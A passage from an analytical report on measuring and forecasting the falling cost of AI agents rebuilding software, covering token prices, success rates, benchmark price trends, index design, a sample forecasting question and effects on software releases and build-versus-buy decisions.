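### Tokens, prices and success rates

The cost per success has three parts:

cost per success = tokens per attempt × average price per token ÷ success rate

The cost of a rebuild is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price per token. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in the ordinary set-up, the number of tokens fell 5.5-fold and the average price rose 1.7-fold, so the cost fell 3.3-fold. The list price doubled, but the average price rose by less because a larger share of Fable 5's tokens were cheap cache reads.

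The cost of a rebuild depends on the kind of tokens used as well as the number. Opus 4.8 used 35% fewer tokens than Opus 4.7 but cost 16% more, because it wrote nearly five times as much and stored far more new text.

**Price per token.** Anthropic's input price for its top public model rose from $5 to $10 with Fable 5, then fell to $8 with Fable 5.2, while the price of cached reads fell much more steeply. At Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens that Fable 5 used on the JavaScript engine would cost about $420 instead of $940.

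Whether and how fast prices are falling across the whole market depends on what is being priced. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same models, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for model quality fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because models that reason before answering increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell.

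Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models but changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the main quality-adjusted estimate of 0.73. A contaminated test can therefore be adequate for ranking models but useless for measuring how fast prices are falling.

The number of tokens used per attempt has moved in both directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used 30% to 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5, at the same list price, on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks. It attributes the increase to more rounds of checking and refining. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 as scoring higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis thinks cost per task, rather than cost per token, determines how much a company can charge for a model.

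**Success rate.** The best solve rate on MirrorCode rose from an estimated 30% to 56% in a year. If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, this would have cut the average cost per success by 46%. The success rate on a single program usually changes more abruptly, staying at zero for years and then climbing quickly. Once it reaches 90%, further improvement can reduce the cost per success by at most another 10%, so larger savings have to come from using fewer or cheaper tokens.

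### Why a rebuild may not follow the 13-fold fall in benchmark prices

The best-known estimate of how fast AI prices are falling is much higher than any of Zhu's. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games, and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

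The rate of decline varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for maths. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary even within maths. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the "cost-of-pass" (the cost per success) fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another. The cost of a rebuild could easily fall at a different rate, and there are several reasons to expect a slower one.

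Much of the fall in cost on benchmarks comes from switching to smaller, cheaper models as soon as one can reach the required score. Switching is harder on a long job. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. A small model may answer a science question as well as a large one did 18 months ago and still fail at a 14-hour rebuild.

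Unlike answering a short question, a rebuild also requires the agent to write thousands of lines of code, run the original program and wait for tests. If the cost of rebuilding gotree fell 75-fold in a year, it would drop from $251 to $3.35. Just writing the code once would cost about $6.40 at Fable 5.2's prices, so only a model with much cheaper tokens could reach $3.35.

The benchmark costs cover all attempts at a given average score, including wrong answers to science questions, which nobody has to fix. In a strict rebuild, the agent has to keep working or start again if even one of 2,000 tests fails.

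Some of the price decline may come from subsidies rather than better technology. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidising the prices that users pay. This caveat applies to every rebuild cost based on list prices. A subsidy would not affect the number of tokens used, which is one reason to publish token counts alongside dollar costs.

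However, the cost of rebuilding a program that AI first rebuilt this year may fall unusually fast for a year or so before the decline slows. Such a program is at the same early point on the curve as GPQA was when a model first reached 75%.

### Are the hardest tasks getting more expensive?

A fixed task can get cheaper while the most advanced work gets more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord worried that this increase was large enough to make METR's time horizons misleading. If each new record requires far more spending than the last, the record could become "the Formula 1 of AI performance", possible but not practical.

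Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. METR had published a chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending per task. Every curve rises and then flattens. On each one, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

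At their sweet spots, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their full horizons. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of an older one, which could have made them look several times too expensive.

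A more basic problem with the calculation is that METR's chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost far less than that limit. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length, because the horizon also depends on successes on much longer tasks, which need the higher limit. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of a task as long as the horizon.

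In METR's data, the leading models' successful runs on tasks close to their time horizons cost roughly 3% as much as human work on the same tasks. That share did not rise from one model generation to the next.

But counting only successful runs leaves out the money spent on failures. Suppose a model succeeds half the time for $1 and otherwise fails after using up its limit of $10. The successful runs cost $1 each, but a user pays $11 per success on average. Ord's method, which looks at the limit, would then be closer to the true cost. In METR's data, including the failures raises the share noticeably for some early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but there is still no clear upward trend.

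The most convincing evidence against a rise in cost comes from capping the spending on each run. When a run counts as a success only if it costs less than 1/32 of what a person would, the horizon still doubles about every three months, almost exactly as fast as without a cap. The cap also limits the cost of failures. A task that takes a person two hours costs $240 at $120 an hour, so the cap is $7.50. With a 50% chance of success, a user needs two attempts on average and pays at most $15 per success, a sixteenth of the human cost. This assumes that tests can identify the successes, as they usually can in a rebuild.

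Ord was therefore probably wrong that hourly costs were rising, at least on METR's tasks. The evidence against him is also limited. The costs are estimated from total token counts, METR used different scaffolds for different models, and few of its tasks take a person more than a working day, whereas a large rebuild would take weeks or months.

Even if the hourly cost stays constant, longer tasks cost more in total. At 3% of $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a 40-hour task costs $144. In the hypothetical example below, the cost of any given task falls to a third in a year, while the longest task AI can do becomes ten times as long.

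| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an 8-hour task | $30 | $10 |
| Cost of an 80-hour task | Not possible | $300 |
| Hourly cost of the hardest possible task | $3.75 | $3.75 |

The fixed 8-hour task now costs a third as much, while the hardest task AI can complete costs ten times as much as before. If the 80-hour task cost $900 instead, the hourly cost would have tripled, as Ord feared, but the 8-hour task would still have become cheaper. The dispute over hourly costs is therefore about the newest and longest tasks, and we could not tell from either side's answer whether the cost of rebuilding gotree is falling.

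Broader data fit this pattern. MIRI finds that newer models do better with any given number of tokens and can make good use of more tokens. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running the leading models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. But that price matters little for tasks that an older or smaller model can do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

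### Is wall-clock time falling too?

Time needs a separate series because the changes that reduce it can affect cost differently. A model that needs fewer steps saves both time and money. Faster hardware saves time but may cost more. Adding agents can also save time but usually uses more tokens.

Another of Seconds_0's contests separates some of these effects. Every agent started from the JavaScript engine that Fable 5 had written and had six hours to fix as many as it could of the 1,865 failures within reach. In the ordinary set-up, the first 466 fixes took 118 minutes for Opus 4.8, 122 for Opus 4.7 and 124 for Fable 5, so the newer model was no faster on this part of the job.

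Parallel agents made a much bigger difference. Fable 5 took 292 minutes to reach 933 fixes in the ordinary set-up and 103 minutes in the parallel one, 2.8 times as fast. Over the whole contest, the parallel run used 2.4 times as many tokens, excluding cache reads. The work suited parallel agents because it consisted of many small, separate bugs, like the early part of Carlini's compiler project.

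Opus 4.8 finished the contest in the ordinary set-up without breaking anything. In the faster parallel set-up, it broke several tests that had passed before, which disqualified it under the rules. A series that recorded only the time to reach a certain number of fixes would not have included this failure.

There is not yet a public series of wall-clock times for successive models doing the same rebuild. Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree would be a better starting point than the 11-day rebuild of Bun, because a single agent rebuilt gotree without human help. If a later model took seven hours in the same scaffold, extra agents could not explain the difference, though faster hardware might.

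## What could a cost index forecast, and how should one be built?

Some forecasts of AI progress already depend on how cheaply and quickly AI will write software. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecasts when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecasters' central estimates ranged from 2028 to 2033.

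For one step in that forecast, the forecasters needed the kind of number that a rebuilding series would supply. They had to guess how long it would take to go from an AI that could do the work at human cost and speed to one that was 30 times cheaper and faster, and their central guesses ranged from 6 to 13.5 months. A 30-fold fall in cost takes about nine and a half months at the 75-fold annual rate that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached benchmark scores, 16 months at their average of 13-fold a year, and more than four and a half years at Zhu's rate of decline of 52% a year. None of these rates comes from large coding jobs.

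AI already meets the "30 times cheaper" condition on some jobs. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the human work, an engineer would have cost 38 to 325 times as much as Claude to rebuild gotree, and would have taken 6 to 49 times as many working hours. But gotree is a single program with thorough tests, and a superhuman coder has to handle all of a company's coding. A cost index could help forecast price and speed, but it can't show when AI will be able to do the rest of a company's coding.

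### What extrapolating earlier series would have predicted

Nobody has published a long cost series for rebuilding one program, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) tracks something similar. It reports the lowest cost of a run that solved at least 60% of Aider, a public benchmark of 225 coding exercises. That cost fell 39-fold, from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025.

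Extending that trend for another year would have given a forecast of about 2 cents for August 2026. At ten cents per million tokens, 2 cents buys 200,000 tokens, or fewer than 900 per exercise, including those used to read the question. The forecast would have been right that the price would keep falling, but it could hardly have kept falling at that rate. The series also starts when a score of 60% was new and expensive, which is when prices tend to fall fastest.

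Time horizons had the opposite problem. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6.

The forecast also depends on the starting date of the data. Using models released since 2023, the same researchers projected that the horizon would reach a working week around December 2026, but they got November 2027 when they used models released since 2019. METR's November update reportedly put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, so the recent trend was roughly right and the longer one was about a year too slow. This is a loose check because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Still, a cost forecast needs a range wide enough to allow for the fall in cost slowing as a task becomes routine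 or speeding up as AI research does.

### Choosing the programs and fixing the rules

A reasonable basket would have twelve programs: four with fewer than 5,000 lines of code, four with 5,000 to 50,000, and four larger ones. Each group should have two public and two private programs, so that differences in size don't skew comparisons between the two kinds. The measurer should choose the programs at random from a longer list of suitable ones. If the measurer picked only programs that AI had already rebuilt, the basket would favour whatever current models are good at.

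The measurer then freezes everything the agent will receive, including the program's exact version, the documentation, the example tests and the operating system. Malo and colleagues recommend setting the acceptance standard before an agent starts, for a similar test of whether companies can replace software they buy. For this index, a rebuild would have to pass every held-out test, and a second series would track rebuilds that pass 95%. It would also be worth keeping another set of tests secret and using them only once a year. If rebuilds that pass the usual held-out tests start failing these, developers have probably begun to train for the index.

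Each attempt needs a spending limit, and the best limit is hard to guess. Instead of guessing, the measurer can give the agent a $3,000 limit that it doesn't know about, then calculate what the cost per success would have been if every attempt had stopped at $30, $100, $300 or $1,000.

Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after spending $120, $150 and $400, and the other two are still failing at $1,000. With a budget of $1,000 per attempt, the five attempts cost $2,670, or $890 per success. With a budget of $300 per attempt, only two succeed, but the total is $1,170, or $585 per success, so giving up early and starting again is cheaper here. The measurer should choose the budget from separate pilot runs, because choosing whichever budget gave the lowest cost in the measured runs would bias the estimates downward.

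Five official attempts per program is a bare minimum. The measurer would repeat them for every major model, following a rule written in advance. For example, the rule could require testing every new general-purpose model from the six largest developers within 30 days of its release. For any given date, the index uses the lowest cost per success among models on sale then.

Each round should also include one old model whose parameters are public, so that no company can change or withdraw it. If the old model's token use shifts, the test equipment has changed. It also makes sense to run every new model in two scaffolds, one that never changes and the best one available. Results from the fixed scaffold are closer to the progress of models alone, while results from the best scaffold are closer to what a well-informed user would pay.

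The index should report dollars, hours and supervision time separately, because combining them would let a change in wages move the index. The dollar series needs token counts beside it, and the hours series should use a single agent. The main runs would allow no help from an engineer, so a smaller set of runs could measure supervision time by letting an engineer help and log every minute.

This leaves out much of what software costs its owner. Malo and colleagues would also record the costs of checking, hosting, integration and later maintenance. An index could capture a small part of the maintenance cost by measuring what it costs an agent to make the same change to every finished rebuild. Some rebuilds that were cheap to write might be expensive to change because their code is messy.

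### Programs that AI can't rebuild yet, and programs that have become trivial

If five attempts at a program, each with a $3,000 budget, all fail, the program's cost per success is unknown but probably above $3,000. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and even at that rate the failures alone would cost about $3,700 per success. Statisticians call such a value censored because they know only that it lies beyond some limit.

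Dropping these programs from the index would leave only the easy ones and hide the fact that AI can't rebuild the rest. Entering their cost as $3,000 would make later progress look too small. If the true cost fell from $20,000 to $2,000, the index would show a fall from $3,000 to $2,000.

A better approach is to report the number of unsolved programs next to the index and add each program after its first success. Its first measured cost becomes its baseline, so adding it doesn't move the index. The measurer can also publish the median cost of the whole basket. If eight of twelve programs are solved, the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest costs, and the four unknown costs don't affect it as long as those two are below $3,000.

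Unsolved programs are also the most expensive to measure. Five failures at $3,000 each cost $15,000, about as much as 60 gotree rebuilds. Someone with a small budget could make two attempts first and run the other three only if either comes close to succeeding.

At the other end, some programs will become so cheap to rebuild that little is left to measure. The measurer could retire a program once two successive models rebuild it on every attempt for less than three times the cost of writing out the code. Its replacement should be of similar size and come from a sealed reserve list. One model has to rebuild both programs before the old one is retired. If the index is then at 10, the new program also starts at 10, and only later changes in its cost count. Statistical agencies do much the same when a product in a consumer price index is no longer sold.

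If newly solved programs keep replacing older ones, the index will keep falling quickly even if the cost of every older program has levelled off. Whoever maintains the index should therefore also publish one for the original twelve programs.

### From five runs to a one-year forecast

An invented example with four programs shows the arithmetic. The table lists five attempts at program B, with a $300 budget, by the best-value models of two successive years.

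| Attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180, pass | $92, pass |
| 2 | $240, pass | $110, pass |
| 3 | $300, fail | $140, pass |
| 4 | $300, fail | $150, pass |
| 5 | $300, fail | $300, fail |
| Total spending | $1,320 | $792 |
| Cost per success | $660 | $198 |

The same calculation for the other programs gives the following results.

| Program | Older model | Newer model | New cost / old cost |
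|---|---|---|---|
| A (small, public) | $40 | $8 | 0.20 |
| B (medium, public) | $660 | $198 | 0.30 |
| C (medium, private) | $900 | $360 | 0.40 |
| D (large, private) | Over $3,000 | $2,400 | Below 0.80 |

The index starts at 100 and follows the geometric mean of the ratios for the three programs that have a cost in both years:

index = 100 × (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40)^(1/3) = 28.8

Rebuilding these programs became about 3.5 times cheaper. The geometric mean gives each program the same weight. Adding up the costs instead would have given an index of 35, and program A would hardly have affected it, although its cost fell the most. Entering $3,000 as the old cost of program D would have given 37, making progress look slower because AI could rebuild one more program.

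If costs fall by the same factor again, the index will be at 8.3 after another year. That factor varied among the three programs, whose costs fell 5-fold, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold. If we treat the programs as a random sample and work with the logarithms of the ratios, the forecast's 80% range is about 5 to 14. Twelve programs with the same spread would narrow the range to about 7 to 10.

That narrower range would be overconfident. It allows for differences between programs but assumes that the general pace of progress won't change, and two years of data contain only one year-on-year change. A forecaster has to use judgment to add uncertainty about the pace. If the annual fall could plausibly be anything from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, the range becomes about 3 to 19. Measuring over several years would give a better idea of how much the pace varies, but measuring more programs would not.

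### A question that forecasters could answer now

A forecasting question has to be precise enough that people who disagree about AI will agree about the answer. One possibility is: "Before 1 January 2028, will a publicly available AI model rebuild gotree for $25 or less per success?" These criteria would settle it:

1. The agent receives the version of gotree, the documentation and the visible tests that MirrorCode used for the $251 run. It writes in the same programming language as in that run and has no source code, internet access or human help.
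2. An attempt succeeds if the new program passes at least 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, including the held-out ones.
3. One model makes five attempts in MirrorCode's scaffold, as a single agent with a budget of $100 per attempt. Only the first five attempts with each model count, so nobody can keep trying until they get lucky.
4. The cost is the list price of all five attempts on the day the first one starts, including failures and cache charges but no discounts, divided by the number of successes.
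5. Anyone can buy access to the model without an invitation.
6. The tester publishes the token counts and the finished programs by 31 January 2028. If nobody else has tested a model by the deadline, the person who wrote the question runs the test on a model named in advance.

The $25 mark is a tenth of what the rebuild cost with Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. To reach it by the end of 2027, the cost would have to fall about fourfold a year. At Zhu's rate of decline, 52% a year, the rebuild would still cost about $74. At Roodman and Bye's rate, 13-fold a year, it would cost about $3.50, less than it now costs to have Claude Fable 5.2 write out the code once. The answer is therefore uncertain. A "yes" could partly reflect a model's memory of gotree, so it would be useful to ask the same question about a private program as well.

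### Does cheaper rebuilding lead to faster research?

A cost index would interest more people if it could also forecast AI progress outside software. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, has driven progress in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. If AI improves first at work that computers can check, a fall in the cost of rebuilding software could be an early sign of what will happen to other work once people find ways to check it.

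The programmer Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), makes a version of this argument about an AI-written program of a million lines, evidently Bun. He is responding to the objection that the job was easy because the old version was there for comparison. He thinks this undersells the result, because people who can build a good checking system and direct the AI properly can have it write highly complex software. On this view, the old program was just one kind of checking system, and engineers can build others. But for a new product, someone first has to decide what the system should check.

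OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers less tidy work, the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, then over those seven months the cost per success would have halved for the shorter tasks and fallen by a factor of 2.7 for the longer ones.

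That appears to support the index, since costs on controlled coding tests have also been falling, but nobody knows whether the cost of an attempt stayed the same. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose 62% between September and October, and OpenAI says the possible reasons include more activity and more expensive models. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't changed.

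The differences between tasks are a bigger problem. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is more like rebuilding software than monitoring is, so a low rebuilding cost would have been a poor guide to which of these jobs agents could do.

Research also involves choosing what to work on. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff still criticised the agents' research judgment. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the staff credited people with them, but they said Codex had helped to produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakness may therefore be temporary, but an index of rebuilding costs wouldn't show any improvement in research judgment.

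The best evidence that better coding agents speed up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

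The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Using the result here is somewhat circular, because METR measured the acceleration largely on tasks with clear answers. It therefore shows that progress on checkable work may be feeding further progress on checkable work. This mainly gives forecasters a reason to expect rebuilding costs to fall faster than the past trend, and is weaker evidence about research whose answers are hard to check.

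### From written code to released software

Cheaper code doesn't lead to a proportional increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent in the study, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases.

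Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to include and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally at the start, a single stage of production with that elasticity follows this formula:

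output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. If human work stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. These figures use equal weights for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling. So if the index fell from 100 to 10, releases could rise modestly, and if it then fell to 1, they could rise by almost nothing more.

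The ceiling rises if agents take over the stages that people do now, as when Sumner's agents reviewed one another's code during the Bun port. An elasticity estimated from the tools of 2022 to 2026 may not hold for later tools. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, where people may accept less review.

Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Either way, the cost of writing a program would not have predicted how many people used it.

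### Building software instead of buying it

A company that can cheaply rebuild a program might stop paying for it. Whether it does depends on more than the cost of writing the code. In simplified form, Malo and colleagues compare these two sums over the time the company expects to use the software:

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = writing + checking + moving over + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failures

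Suppose that buying a program for three years costs a company $42,000. Building a replacement costs $20,000 for writing, $10,000 for checking, $5,000 for moving over, $18,000 for hosting and maintenance, and $5,000 for expected failures, or $58,000 in total. If writing becomes ten times cheaper, the total drops to $40,000, and building becomes the better choice. If writing becomes ten times cheaper again, the company saves only another $1,800. An index of rebuilding costs could help predict when a company will switch from buying to building if the two totals are close, but only for someone who knows the other costs. Malo and colleagues also allow for things that are hard to price, such as trust and control, which could favor either choice.

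Evidence from the market is mixed. In the United States, packaged software that companies buy rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software they build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures measure in-house software by developers' pay, so they would not show an increase if a team built twice as much for the same pay. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. That suggests some buying decisions are changing, but nobody knows how much money was involved or how well the replacements work.

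The evidence from individual products is also mixed. Yearly installs of Bruno, an open-source alternative to the developer tool Postman, grew from almost none to 54% of Postman's on Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs. But Postman's installs rose too, and Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so AI may have had little to do with Bruno's growth.

The Craft suite is a clearer case of AI copying commercial software. Its developers started twelve applications modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel, and the project reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. But in their plans, the developers rate the applications a median of 50% ready for real work. A forecast of when customers would leave Adobe or Microsoft would have been far too early if it were based on how fast the code was written.

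### Testing whether the index leads anything

Researchers can find out what rebuilding costs predict by recording them alongside other measures and making the predictions in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several suitable measures, including how researchers divide their time, the share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital, and controlled trials of people working with and without AI. The paper treats tests of AI ability as early signs of what AI could automate, and warns that no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

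To test whether the rebuilding index helps predict software releases, a forecaster could predict next year's releases twice, first from past releases alone and then with the index added. If the second forecast is repeatedly closer, the index is a useful leading indicator for releases. If it isn't, the index may still be a good measure of rebuilding costs. The comparison will take years, because many measures of technology are rising at once, and two rising series can look related even when neither helps to predict the other.

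The 2026 Stack Overflow survey of developers provides a baseline for purchases, with 18.6% of those who build software in-house saying they were replacing paid vendors. Malo and colleagues propose checking by 2028 whether that share has risen. If the cost of rebuilding ordinary business programs has fallen tenfold by then and the share is still about 18.6%, forecasters should stop using rebuilding costs to predict what companies will buy.
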